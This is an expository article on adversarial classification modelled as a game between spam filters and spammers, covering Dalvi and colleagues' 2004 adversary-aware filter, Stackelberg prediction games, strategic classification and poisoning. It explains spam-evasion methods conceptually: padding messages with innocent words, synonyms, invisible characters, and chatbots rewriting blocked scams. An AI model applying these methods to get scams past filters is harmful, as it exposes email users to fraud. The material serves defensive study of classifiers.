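# Adversarial classification as a game: classifiers that anticipate their attackers

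## Classifiers whose inputs come from opponents

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. A spam filter sorts email into spam and legitimate mail, and a fraud detector sorts payments into suspect and ordinary ones. Engineers usually build classifiers by machine learning. They collect examples that people have labeled and run a training procedure to search for a rule that reproduces the labels. Adversarial classification is the study of classifiers that receive some of their inputs from people who alter those inputs to cause errors. Much of the theory models this contest as a game between a learner (or defender), who chooses the classifier, and an attacker, who changes inputs so that the classifier errs in the attacker's favor.

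A classifier can err in two ways. The "positive" class is the one it looks for, here the malicious one, so a legitimate message in the spam folder is a false positive and a spam message in the inbox is a false negative. Many classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) illustrates how the choice of threshold trades one error against the other. The best choice depends on how much harm each error does, and the two are rarely equally harmful. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a founding paper of the field, penalized its spam filter 1 point for each spam message it missed and 10, 100 or 1,000 points for each legitimate message it blocked. With the penalty at 10, the filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages in the test set. At 1,000 it missed 165, because it needed much stronger evidence before blocking a message.

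Error counts like these predict future errors only if future mail resembles the mail in the sample. The usual assumption is that training examples and later inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard formulation of machine learning also assumes that a model's predictions don't affect the process that generates the data.

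### Drift, and change that depends on the classifier

The spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues attacked was a naive Bayes classifier, which gives each word a weight according to how much more often it occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and blocks the message if the total is too high. If "free" weighs 3, "pills" weighs 4, and the filter blocks anything above 2, a message with both words scores 7 and is blocked. If the spammer appends three words common in legitimate mail, each weighing −2, the total falls to 1 and the message goes through. When Dalvi and colleagues let a simulated spammer add up to 20 words per message, the number of spam messages the filter missed rose from 94 to 481, which was all of them. Its false positives stayed at two because the legitimate mail was unchanged.

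Spammers still pad messages with harmless-looking text, as they did in 2004. *Technique developed to evade traditional spam filters* (Barracuda, 2026), a report from a company that sells email security, counts more than a million attacks since April in a campaign that hides such text in its messages. Spammers in 2004 also broke up suspicious words with stray punctuation, and *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes attackers now using invisible characters instead. *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a toolkit that tests scam emails against spam filters and rewrites the blocked ones until they pass.

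Data change for other reasons too, and machine learning has long called such change concept drift. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) gives two hospital examples. As a population ages, the patients who reach a hospital change, whatever software the hospital runs. A system that predicts how urgently patients need care may itself alter who turns up and when. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) calls the first kind of change intrinsic drift and the second performative drift. The standard remedy for intrinsic drift is to retrain on recent data, which works tolerably if the world changes slowly. Dalvi and colleagues saw that this remedy does not address spam, because learners built for drift allow for data that change over time but not for change that is "a function of the classifier itself".

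Under ordinary drift, inputs at time $t$ come from a distribution $P_t$, whichever classifier is running. When the change depends on the classifier, they come from $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's parameters. The function $\mathcal{D}$, which maps each classifier to the distribution of inputs that arrive once it is in use, is the response map (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call it the distribution map). If installing a different filter on Monday would have changed Tuesday's mail, the inputs depend on the classifier. This distinction does not depend on whether an adversary caused the change. A spammer who switches from pills to counterfeit watches because watches sell better produces drift, but the same spammer is responding to the filter when he misspells "pills" to get past it.

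Real mail contains both, and Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, write the mixture down directly:

$$\mathcal{D}_t(\theta) = (1-\alpha_t)\,\mathcal{D}(\theta) + \alpha_t P_t$$

Here $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data at time $t$ that would have arrived anyway.

The distinction matters for retraining. A learner that retrains fits its new filter to mail that attackers sent in response to the old one, and attackers then respond to the new filter with different mail. This process may settle on one filter, but as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain, that filter is only the best one for the mail it brings in itself. Another filter, which would have brought in other mail, may do better, and the learner generally can't tell this from the data it has. An adversary-aware learner, meaning one that takes the attacker's expected response into account when it chooses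 a filter, therefore looks for the filter that does best on the mail that filter will cause to arrive.

### The contest as a game

Game theory has terms for describing such choices. In a game, each player has a set of actions and a utility, which is a number that measures how much the player values an outcome. A small invented example will introduce the other terms.

Suppose a day of mail without spam is worth 3 to the learner, and disguised spam that reaches the inboxes does 2 points of damage. The learner can run its filter alone or add human reviewers, who catch all the disguised spam. Reviewers cost 1 on a day without spam and 3 on a day with it. The attacker can stay away and earn nothing, or send disguised spam, which earns 2 if it gets through and costs 1 to disguise. The cost of disguise is the manipulation cost, which is what an attacker gives up by changing an input from its preferred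 form. In practice, much of it is lost sales, because a message vague enough to pass any filter may no longer sell anything. Each cell lists the learner's utility first.

| | Attacker sends disguised spam | Attacker stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Learner runs the filter alone | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Learner adds reviewers | 0, −1 | 2, 0 |

The payoffs come from a standard example in *Computing Game-Theoretic Solutions and Applications to Security* (Conitzer, 2012), with 1 subtracted from both of the attacker's payoffs in the second row. The subtraction makes the numbers fit the story without changing any player's choice.

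A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player given what the other does. The attacker's best response is to send spam if the learner runs the filter alone (1 rather than 0) and to stay away if the learner uses reviewers (0 rather than −1). The learner's best response is always to run the filter alone, because using reviewers lowers its payoff by 1 whatever the attacker does. If the two choose at the same time, the learner therefore runs the filter alone, the attacker anticipates this and sends spam, and each gets 1. These choices form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone.

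In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds after seeing the commitment. If the learner leads and commits to using reviewers, the attacker sends no spam and the learner gets 2 instead of 1. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that the commitment has to be absolute. Once the attacker has decided not to send spam, the learner would gain a point by dropping the reviewers, and an attacker who expects this will send the spam.

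The learner can do better still by committing to a probability. Suppose it puts reviewers on 51 percent of days, chosen at random, and the attacker knows the percentage but not the days. Sending spam would then lose the attacker slightly on average, so the attacker stays away and the learner averages 0.49 × 3 + 0.51 × 2 = 2.49. As the share of reviewed days falls toward one half, the learner's average approaches 2.5.

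A deployed filter resembles a commitment, since the learner installs it and spammers then probe it at leisure. Vorobeychik (2016), in *Adversarial AI*, regards this order of moves, defender first and attacker second, as the major idea that adversarial machine learning can borrow from the study of physical security. Shah notes in lecture slides on game theory that a leader never does worse than in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, but also that the leader's ability to randomize and its knowledge of the follower's rewards matter for this advantage.

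A learner that does not know the attacker's payoffs could use a minimax strategy, the one whose worst possible outcome is least bad (Conitzer says "maximin" when the numbers are gains, as here). The learner's worst outcome is 1 with the filter alone and 0 with reviewers, so it runs the filter alone, gets spam, and ends with 1. It avoids reviewers in case the attacker keeps sending spam to them at a loss, which this attacker would never do.

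That gap disappears in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Conitzer shows that the minimax, Nash and Stackelberg recommendations coincide in such games if players may randomize. The learner already knows the attacker's utilities, since they are its own with the sign changed. The game in the table above is not zero-sum, and neither is spam, because what a spammer loses by manipulating messages is not a gain for the learner.

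### Poisoned data, and people who are not enemies

Attackers can also interfere with a classifier's training. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls this poisoning and separates it from attacks on a deployed model, which include evasion. A poisoner adds or alters training examples to produce a bad classifier. Loiseau describes an attack on SpamBayes, a filter that classifies mail by its content, in which an attacker who controls only 1 percent of the training set sends spam containing as many words as possible. The filter learns to treat ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks so much legitimate mail that the user turns it off.

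The games from here on concern evasion, in which the learner has clean training data and the attacker changes only what it submits afterward. Evasion can still affect training if, for example, a filter retrains every week on incoming mail, because this week's evasive messages become part of next week's training set.

Some people who alter their inputs to a classifier are not attackers in the usual sense. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that children from homes with many books do better at school. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents could buy more books. This would be gaming, but it would be neither dishonest nor against the rules. Strategic classification means classifying people who spend money or effort to change their features and get a favorable label, whether or not they are hostile. Fybish and Susnjak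 give the example of a patient who exaggerates symptoms because "high-risk" patients get follow-up care.

Hardt and colleagues model this as a Stackelberg game between a Jury and a Contestant. Jury publishes a classifier $f$, which returns 1 for "accept" and −1 for "reject". Contestant, whose true features are $x$, may present altered features $\Delta(x)$ at a cost $c(x, \Delta(x))$, and tries to maximize $f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$. Since acceptance raises the first term by 2, Contestant will alter its features to get accepted if the cost is below 2. Jury wants its verdict on the altered features to match the correct verdict on the original ones.

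Suppose the school wants families with at least 101 books, and each extra book costs a family 0.05. A family will buy up to 39 books for a place, because 40 would cost as much as the place is worth. If the school publishes a cutoff of 101, every family with 62 or more books gets in. If it anticipates the purchases and publishes a cutoff of 140 instead, only families that started with at least 101 get in. The school then makes no errors, but deserving families with fewer than 140 books have to buy books they do not need.

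*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) traces this line of research to Hardt and colleagues and to an earlier paper by Brückner and Scheffer, who wrote about adversaries such as spammers. The mathematics is similar, but the relation between the players differs, since a school and a good applicant both gain when the applicant gets in. Hardt and colleagues contrast this with the 2004 spam game, which they mistakenly describe as zero-sum. In that game, blocking a legitimate message greatly lowers the filter's utility but gains the spammer nothing.

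### Two questions

The first question is whether the best defense against adaptive attackers must model what the attackers want. The table suggests that it must, since a learner who knows the attacker's payoffs can get nearly 2.5, while the cautious one gets 1. Loiseau gives an even starker example, in which a defender decides whether to monitor a network and an attacker decides whether to attack it. In the only equilibrium, both randomize, and the defender monitors with probability $\beta_s/(\beta_c+\beta_s)$, where $\beta_s$ is the attacker's gain from an undetected attack and $\beta_c$ is its loss from a detected one. This probability does not depend on the defender's own costs.

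But to get its 2, the learner needed to know only that the spam stops when the reviewers start. It could have found that out by trying each arrangement for a week, without knowing why spammers send spam. Learning the response map this way may be easier than learning the attacker's goals. It may also be safer, because a prediction derived from those goals can be wrong if the attacker pursues them badly. Dalvi and colleagues, who wrote down a utility for their spammer, thought it highly unrealistic to expect optimal play from an opponent.

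The second question is what kind of system results from building such knowledge in. A spam filter is a narrow service, an AI system that performs one bounded task for its users. Some proposals for advanced AI, known as comprehensive AI services, would rely on many such systems instead of a single general agent. An agent, roughly, chooses actions for their effects on the world. Adding an opponent model to a filter might look like a step toward making it an agent. An opponent model is a representation of the spammer's abilities, responses, beliefs or goals that the filter uses to predict the spammer's behavior.

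Answering the first question does not settle the second. An engineer could work out the 51 percent and type it into a scheduling script, and that number would be the script's only information about spammers. Another system might estimate the spammer's payoffs from the traffic every night and reset the number itself, though on most days the two would defend the inbox in the same way.

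## A spam filter and a spammer as players

The filter that Dalvi and colleagues built in 2004 computes, for each incoming message, which spam messages a spammer would have disguised as that one and how common those messages are. To do this, they had to specify what a spammer gains, what he loses by each change to a message, and what he knows about the filter.

The basic game has two moves. The attacker disguises spam to get past an ordinary naive Bayes filter, and the learner then replaces that filter with the one that works best against those disguises.

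### What each player wants

The model represents a message as a list of features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$. In the simplest version, each word in the vocabulary has one feature, which equals 1 if the message contains the word and 0 if it doesn't. Each message also has a true class $y$, either spam (+) or innocent (−). The learner chooses a classifier $C$, which assigns a class to every possible message. The attacker chooses a function $A$, which turns each spam message $x$ into the version he sends, $A(x)$. He cannot alter other people's mail, so $A(x) = x$ for innocent messages.

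The learner's expected utility is

$$U_L = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_L\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - \sum_{i \in M} V_i\Big]$$

Here $P(x,y)$ is the probability that a message $x$ of class $y$ arises before any tampering, and $u_L(c,y)$ is what the learner gains or loses by labeling a message of class $y$ as $c$. $V_i$ is the cost of measuring feature $i$, and $M$ is the set of features that the classifier uses. Checking an email for a word takes almost no effort, so the measurement costs can be ignored in spam filtering. They matter in counterterrorism, where measuring a feature can take a large staff and expensive equipment.

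The attacker's expected utility has the same form:

$$U_A = \sum_{x,y} P(x,y)\Big[u_A\big(C(A(x)),\,y\big) - W\big(x,\,A(x)\big)\Big]$$

$W$ is the manipulation cost, the sum of the costs of the individual changes. In the experiments, the attacker earned 20 for each spam message that got through and nothing otherwise, and in the simplest scenario each added word cost 1. The learner earned 1 for each correct label, lost 1 for each missed spam message, and lost 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message it blocked.

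### The cheapest disguise

A naive Bayes filter adds up evidence feature by feature:

$$\ln\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} = \ln\frac{P(+)}{P(-)} + \sum_i \ln\frac{P(x_i\mid +)}{P(x_i\mid -)}$$

The left side is the log-odds that the message is spam. The first term on the right reflects how common spam is overall, and each later term is one feature's contribution, which the filter estimates by counting words in its training mail. The method is called "naive" because adding the terms is correct only if words occur independently within each class, which they don't.

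The filter blocks a message if blocking has the higher expected utility, which works out to

$$\frac{P(+\mid x)}{P(-\mid x)} > \frac{u_L(-,-) - u_L(+,-)}{u_L(+,+) - u_L(-,+)}$$

With a false-positive penalty of 10, the right side is (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5, so the filter blocks a message only if it is more than 5.5 times as likely to be spam as innocent. Penalties of 100 and 1,000 raise this threshold to 50.5 and 500.5. Dalvi and colleagues define a message's gap as its log-odds of being spam minus the logarithm of the threshold. If the gap is positive, the spammer must alter the message to close the gap or give up on that message.

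Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that the two kinds of error are equally bad. The threshold ratio is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the filter blocks anything with log-odds above 0. A spam message $x$ has log-odds of 3.0. The spammer adds a word whose odds of appearing are about nine times higher in innocent mail than in spam, which lowers the log-odds by 2.2. He adds another whose odds are about five times higher, which lowers them by 1.6. The disguised message $x'$ has log-odds of −0.8, so the filter lets it pass. Each added word reduces the spammer's payoff by 1, for a total of 2, and the delivery adds 20.

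In general, the attacker wants the cheapest set of changes that closes the gap. Let $\delta_{i,v}$ equal 1 if he changes feature $i$ to the value $v$ and 0 if he doesn't, and let $\Delta_{i,v}$ be the amount by which that change lowers the log-odds. His problem is an integer program, an optimization over whole-number choices:

$$\min \sum_{i,v} W_i(x_i,v)\,\delta_{i,v} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i,v} \Delta_{i,v}\,\delta_{i,v} \ge \text{gap}(x), \quad \sum_v \delta_{i,v} \le 1 \text{ for each } i$$

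The last condition prevents the spammer from giving one feature two values at once. If the lowest-cost solution costs less than the 20 he would gain, he sends the disguised version. Otherwise he sends the original.

When every word costs the same, the attacker can simply add the most innocent words first. Unequal prices make the problem harder. It then contains the knapsack problem, in which someone must choose items of different weights and values to fill a bag, and which is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly. Dalvi and colleagues get around this by rounding the log-odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which solves small versions of a problem and reuses the answers in larger ones. Let $F(i,w)$ be the lowest cost of reducing the log-odds by $w$ units using only the first $i$ features. Then

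$$F(i,w) = \min_v\big[\,W_i(x_i,v) + F(i-1,\; w - \Delta_{i,v})\,\big]$$

where leaving a feature alone costs nothing and achieves nothing. If $w$ is zero or less, the cost is 0, and if no features remain and $w$ is still positive, the cost is infinite.

Suppose the spammer pays 0.1 per letter and must lower the log-odds by 3 points, or 30 units of a tenth of a point each. A five-letter word lowers them by 15 units, a six-letter word by 16, and a twelve-letter word by 22. The first word alone isn't enough, but the first two together are, at a cost of 0.5 + 0.6, so $F(2,30) = 1.1$. Pairing the twelve-letter word with the five-letter word would also work but would cost 1.7, so the cheapest disguise leaves out the word that lowers the log-odds most. The procedure's running time grows with the number of units in the gap multiplied by the number of possible feature values. Dalvi and colleagues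 also found a test that rules out some cases where no disguise fits the budget. For example, if no change lowers the log-odds by more than 2.2 per unit of cost, a budget of 20 can't close a gap above 44.

### The learner's revised probability

Once spammers send $x'$ in place of $x$, the plain filter's estimate of how often spam looks like $x'$ is out of date. Its other estimates still hold, because disguise changes neither the share of spam in the mail nor the innocent messages. The learner therefore has to revise only one quantity:

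$$P_A(x'\mid +) = \sum_{x:\,A(x)=x'} P(x\mid +)$$

This is the combined probability of all the spam messages that the attacker would turn into $x'$. It includes $x'$ itself if he would send it unchanged, either because the plain filter already passes it or because no disguise is worth making. The aware filter uses this probability instead of the old one and otherwise decides as before.

In the running example, let $P(x\mid\text{spam}) = 0.050$, $P(x'\mid\text{spam}) = 0.0045$ and $P(x'\mid\text{innocent}) = 0.010$, with equal priors and symmetric costs. Real messages have far smaller probabilities, but only the ratios matter. The plain filter compares 0.0045 with 0.010 and passes $x'$. The aware filter adds 0.050 to the spam side, because a spammer who starts with $x$ will send $x'$ instead. It compares at least 0.0545 with 0.010 and blocks the message.

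The 0.0545 is a minimum because other spam can end up as $x'$ too. Some spam messages already contain one of the two innocent words, and their cheapest disguise is to add the other. Dalvi and colleagues prove that if $x'$ is the cheapest disguise for $x$, it is also the cheapest for every partly disguised version of $x$. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps. Suppose that adding either word multiplies a message's probability under spam by 0.3, which fits the figures above (0.050 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0045). Each of the two half-disguised versions then has a probability of 0.015, which raises the total to 0.0845.

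A filter can't search every message that might have been the original, so the one that Dalvi and colleagues built undoes a single change at a time and keeps the results that the plain filter would have blocked. Removing the first innocent word from $x'$ raises the log-odds to 1.4, and removing the second raises them to 0.8, so both results count. Adding up only these one-step originals gives 0.015 + 0.015 + 0.0045 = 0.0345. This underestimates the total, since it omits $x$ itself, but it still exceeds 0.010. They used this lower bound in their experiments and found that it worked well. Their filter simulates the attacker while it is running, which takes less than 5 milliseconds per message.

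### The test on Ling-Spam

The main test used Ling-Spam, a public collection of 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. According to *An Evaluation of Naive Bayesian Anti-Spam Filtering*, by Androutsopoulos, Koutsias and colleagues, the legitimate messages come from a mailing list for linguists and the spam from the first author's inbox.

Dalvi and colleagues simulated three kinds of attacker. The first adds words at a cost of 1 each. The second also adds words, but at 0.1 per character, which limits him to about 200 characters. The third replaces words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English word meanings, at 1 per replacement. He represents a spammer who wants to keep his sales pitch but replace suspicious words such as "cheap". Each cell in the table gives the number of spam messages missed, then the number of legitimate messages blocked.

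| Filter and mail | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain filter, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Plain filter, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Aware filter, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Plain filter, added words priced by length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
| Aware filter, added words priced by length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
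| Plain filter, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Aware filter, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

The aware filter recovers everything the plain filter lost to added words. With a penalty of 10, missed spam falls from 481 messages back to 93. The aware filter recovers only part of the loss to synonyms, where missed spam falls from 408 messages to 164, still 70 more than before the attack.

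Dalvi and colleagues do not explain the difference. A likely reason is that padded messages are more alike. Every spammer who adds words starts with the same few at the top of the list, and innocent senders seldom use all of them in one message. Synonyms vary with the text they replace, so a message disguised with them may look much like an innocent one.

The aware filter also blocked fewer innocent messages. Since the spammer in this game rarely sends spam unaltered, a message that looks like undisguised spam is probably innocent, and the filter lets it through. This greatly affects the scores when penalties are high. Against added words at a penalty of 1,000, the counts in the table give the aware filter a total utility of 2,565, compared with 930 for the plain filter. One innocent message, which the plain filter blocked and the aware filter delivered, accounts for 1,001 of the 1,635 points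 between them. The recovery of missed spam is much firmer evidence than the utility scores because it involves hundreds of messages.

The collection probably made the task easier. As Androutsopoulos and colleagues acknowledge, mail from a linguistics list is more focused on one topic than most people's mail. Its specialist vocabulary gives the attacker words that strongly indicate legitimate mail, but those words are conspicuous in an advertisement. Dalvi and colleagues repeated the test on a second collection of 789 spam messages and 642 messages about conferences and jobs. On this collection, the attacks pushed the plain filter's average utility below zero, while the aware filter still caught a large percentage of the spam. Filters trained on the linguistics collection and tested on the second did only slightly worse than filters trained on the second, which suggests the method can tolerate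 some ordinary drift.

### Why repeated play went in circles

A real spammer would respond to the aware filter, and the learner would respond to him in turn. Dalvi and colleagues tested this exchange on Ling-Spam with an attacker who disguises spam by adding words. The attacker's algorithm doesn't apply directly to the aware filter, which is not a naive Bayes filter, so they had him train a naive Bayes imitation on the aware filter's classifications and disguise his next batch of spam to evade the imitation. The learner then computed its best response to those disguises. The imitations performed almost as well as the filters they copied, so the attacker was not designing his disguises against a much weaker filter.

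The aware filter beat the plain one in every round, but the contest never settled down. The learner's utility alternated between two values.

The attacker's choice of words explains this. Suppose "phonology" and "syntax" are the most innocent words in the first round, so the attacker puts them in all his spam. The next imitation learns from mail in which both words are common in spam, so it no longer counts them as innocent, and the attacker switches to "seminar" and "abstract". Now "phonology" and "syntax" appear almost only in real linguists' mail, so the imitation after that counts them as innocent again, and the attacker goes back to them.

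Each imitation learned only from the latest round of mail, so it retained nothing about the words the attacker had used two rounds earlier. Training on several rounds at once might have broken this particular cycle, because both sets of words would have stayed suspicious. The attacker might then have found a third set, and Dalvi and colleagues left open whether and when such play converges.

### What the players know

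In the basic game, the attacker knows every parameter of the plain filter, including the learner's costs, but believes that the learner is unaware of him. The learner knows the attacker's costs and gains, and knows that he holds this mistaken belief. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, point out that this is a simplification, since the attacker responds to the initial filter and not to the adaptive one that Dalvi and colleagues propose. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, call the scheme a "forward myopic version" of the full game, since each player answers the other's last move without looking further ahead.

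The learner's advantage depends heavily on the attacker's mistake. In the running example, the spammer always disguises $x$ as $x'$, so $P_A(x\mid\text{spam})$ is zero and the aware filter treats $x$ as legitimate. A spammer who understood this could send $x$ undisguised and gain the full 20, whereas sending $x'$ would lose him 2.

In the experiment, the plain filter caught 387 of the 481 spam messages before the attack, at a penalty of 10. The word-adding attack got all 387 through, so each had a disguise the spammer would be willing to use. By the formula, the aware filter would therefore deliver all 387 if the spammer sent them unaltered. The published results don't include this test.

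A more cautious learner could block both versions. Also blocking $x$ would stop only about 0.25 percent of the innocent mail in the example. But the formula gives the best response to one exact prediction, and under that prediction spammers never send $x$, so blocking it appears to lose innocent mail without stopping any spam.

Errors about the attacker's payoffs can cause the same failure. If the filter is designed on the assumption that a delivery is worth 20 to the spammer when it is worth only 5, it will be prepared for ten-word disguises that he would never use. He will send those messages undisguised, and the filter will pass them. Dalvi and colleagues accept that the two sides are unlikely to know each other's parameters in practice, but they think each could make a rough guess. Rios Insua and colleagues are less willing to assume that the learner knows the attacker's parameters, because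 attackers try to conceal information about themselves. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, object to the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the filter.

*Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach* (Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues, 2018) tests what happens when a spam filter's model of the attacker is slightly wrong. The experiment used 4,601 emails and an attacker who could add at most one word. One filter used exact values for the attacker's estimates of how likely each message was to be blocked, and the other used a range of values. The two did about equally well when the attacker behaved roughly as assumed. As the attacker departed further from the assumption, the filter with exact values lost accuracy, while the other stayed above 87 percent in every setting. However, allowing for too much uncertainty lowered accuracy against an attacker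 who behaved as expected.

The learner also has to know which changes the attacker can make. The review of earlier studies in *A Comprehensive Analysis of Adversarial Attacks against Spam Filters* (2025) shows that word addition and substitution have remained common in tests of spam filters. Spammers can also have a language model rewrite the text. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, got up to 73.7 percent of spam past a filter this way, with most message headers removed, compared with at most 0.4 percent when they replaced suspicious words.

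### Why the authors set Nash equilibrium aside

A Nash equilibrium would remove the attacker's mistaken belief, since each player's strategy would be a best response to the other's actual strategy. Dalvi and colleagues considered this solution but rejected it, mainly because the game was too large.

With $n$ yes-or-no features there are $2^n$ possible messages. A classifier can label each message in two ways, so the learner has $2^{2^n}$ possible actions, one for each classifier. A vocabulary of five words allows 32 messages and about 4.3 billion classifiers. For games that are not zero-sum, the best general algorithms that Dalvi and colleagues knew of could take time exponential in the number of actions, and so triply exponential in the number of features. Switching to correlated equilibrium, a looser concept in which the players may coordinate through a shared signal, would remove only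 one of the three exponentials.

The game is easier to solve in one case, where each change to a message either has a cost of 1 for the attacker or is impossible. The game then always has a Nash equilibrium, and an algorithm can find it in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. But that number doubles with each word added to the vocabulary, and the algorithm also needs the exact probability of every message, which neither player knows.

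Research on human players gives some support to their other objection, that real opponents don't play optimally. Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri (2012), in *Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, report that people's first moves often deviate systematically from equilibrium, and that "level-k" models often predict those moves better than equilibrium does. In these models, a level-0 player follows a simple rule and a player at each higher level best-responds to the level below. The plain filter is at level 0, the spammer who disguises his mail is at level 1, the aware filter is at level 2, and the spammer who defeats it by sending undisguised spam is at level 3. Because spammers can send millions of messages and learn from what gets through, this evidence about first moves applies best to the start of the contest.

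The argument from size is weaker now than it was in 2004, at least for games with a different structure. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, criticize the earlier model because each player adapts only once, and they give an efficient algorithm for finding every Nash equilibrium of their own game. Their attacker chooses freely among all possible attacks, rather than starting with a particular message and being penalized for changing it. Each attack brings him a known reward, and he incurs a fixed penalty if the defender detects him. Dritsoula and colleagues prove that the defender can ignore almost all classifiers and randomize among those that flag attacks whose reward exceeds some threshold. With 32 possible attacks, this leaves at most 33 classifiers out of 4.3 billion. The defender must know the attacker's rewards to identify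 these classifiers, because the thresholds apply to those rewards. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) extends the approach to a defender who is unsure of the attacker's payoff, and describes the best classifiers with a small number of parameters that doesn't grow with the number of possible attacks.

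## Stackelberg prediction games: the learner commits, the attacker responds

The aware filter of 2004 was the best response to disguises aimed at an older filter. A spammer who studied the aware filter could get past it by sending spam undisguised. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) removed this weakness by treating the contest as a Stackelberg game, in which the learner commits to the classifier that will do best after the attacker has seen it and responded. Their model, the Stackelberg prediction game, need not be zero-sum, because a fraudster's pursuit of profit is not simply the opposite of an email provider's aims.

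### The two cost functions

The classifier is linear. Like the naive Bayes filter, it scores a message $x$ by adding up its weighted features, $w \cdot x$. A positive score means spam ($y = +1$) and a negative score means legitimate mail ($y = -1$). The learner chooses the weights $w$. The attacker then replaces each message $x_i$ in a sample of $n$ past messages with an altered version $\hat{x}_i$. The altered sample stands in for future mail, which neither player has seen.

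Both players try to minimize a cost:

$$C_L = \sum_{i=1}^n c^L_i\,\ell_L(w\cdot\hat{x}_i,\,y_i) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

$$C_A = \sum_{i=1}^n c^A_i\,\ell_A(w\cdot\hat{x}_i,\,y_i) + \frac{\rho_A}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{1}{2}\lVert \hat{x}_i - x_i\rVert^2$$

The loss functions $\ell_L$ and $\ell_A$ measure how much a score harms each player, and the factors $c_i$ let some messages matter more than others. The learner's last term penalizes large weights, a common precaution against fitting noise in the training sample. The attacker's last term penalizes manipulation. It grows with the square of the distance he moves a message, and $\rho_A$ scales it. Because the distance is squared, several small changes incur a smaller penalty than one large change of the same total size.

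Brückner and Scheffer model all senders of mail, legitimate and abusive, as a single attacker, which they call the data generator. The choice of $\ell_A$ therefore also determines how honest senders behave in the model.

The learner's problem is

$$\min_w \; \max_{\hat{X}\in R(w)} C_L(w,\hat{X}), \qquad R(w) = \arg\min_{X'} C_A(w,X')$$

Here $R(w)$ is the set of the attacker's best responses to $w$. If there are several, the maximum selects the one with the highest loss for the learner. This is called the pessimistic treatment of ties. The whole problem is a bilevel program, because one optimization contains another.

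### From two levels to one

Bilevel programs are NP-hard in general, even if every objective and constraint is linear. A small game illustrates why. A leader picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, and a follower then picks the largest $b$ that exceeds neither $a$ nor $1-a$. If the leader's objective heavily penalizes $b$, the leader has to choose $a = 0$ or $a = 1$, the only values that force $b$ to zero. The follower's response therefore makes a continuous variable act as a binary one. With enough such followers, a bilevel program can encode any problem made of yes-or-no choices, including hard ones like the knapsack problem.

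The difficulty comes from the limits on the follower. His response rises with $a$ up to one half and then falls, with a sharp corner between, and methods that follow slopes fail at corners. Brückner and Scheffer avoid the corners by removing the limits. They assume that the attacker can move a message to any point in the feature space, and that his loss is smooth and convex in the score, meaning that its slope never decreases as the score rises. His cost for each message then has a single lowest point, where the slope is zero:

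$$c^A_i\,\ell_A'(w\cdot\hat{x}_i,\,y_i)\,w + \frac{\rho_A}{n}(\hat{x}_i - x_i) = 0$$

Solving for the altered message gives

$$\hat{x}_i = x_i + \tau_i w, \qquad \tau_i = -\frac{n\,c^A_i}{\rho_A}\,\ell_A'\big(w\cdot x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\;y_i\big)$$

The attacker moves every message along the weight vector $w$, and the scalar $\tau_i$ determines how far. Movement perpendicular to $w$ would add to his cost without changing the score.

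For example, suppose the weights are (2, 1) and a spam message has features (1, 1), so it scores 3. If $\tau$ is −0.2, the attacker moves the message to (0.6, 0.8), which lowers the score to 2 and has a squared distance of 0.2. Lowering the score to 2 by changing only the second feature would require a squared distance of 1, which is five times as large.

The learner can now replace the attacker's whole optimization with this formula. Since the altered score is $w\cdot x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2$, the two levels collapse into one:

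$$\min_{w,\,\tau}\; \sum_i c^L_i\,\ell_L\big(w\cdot x_i + \tau_i\lVert w\rVert^2,\;y_i\big) + \frac{\rho_L}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

subject to the equation for each $\tau_i$. Ties no longer matter, because all of the attacker's best responses to a message have the same features and therefore the same score.

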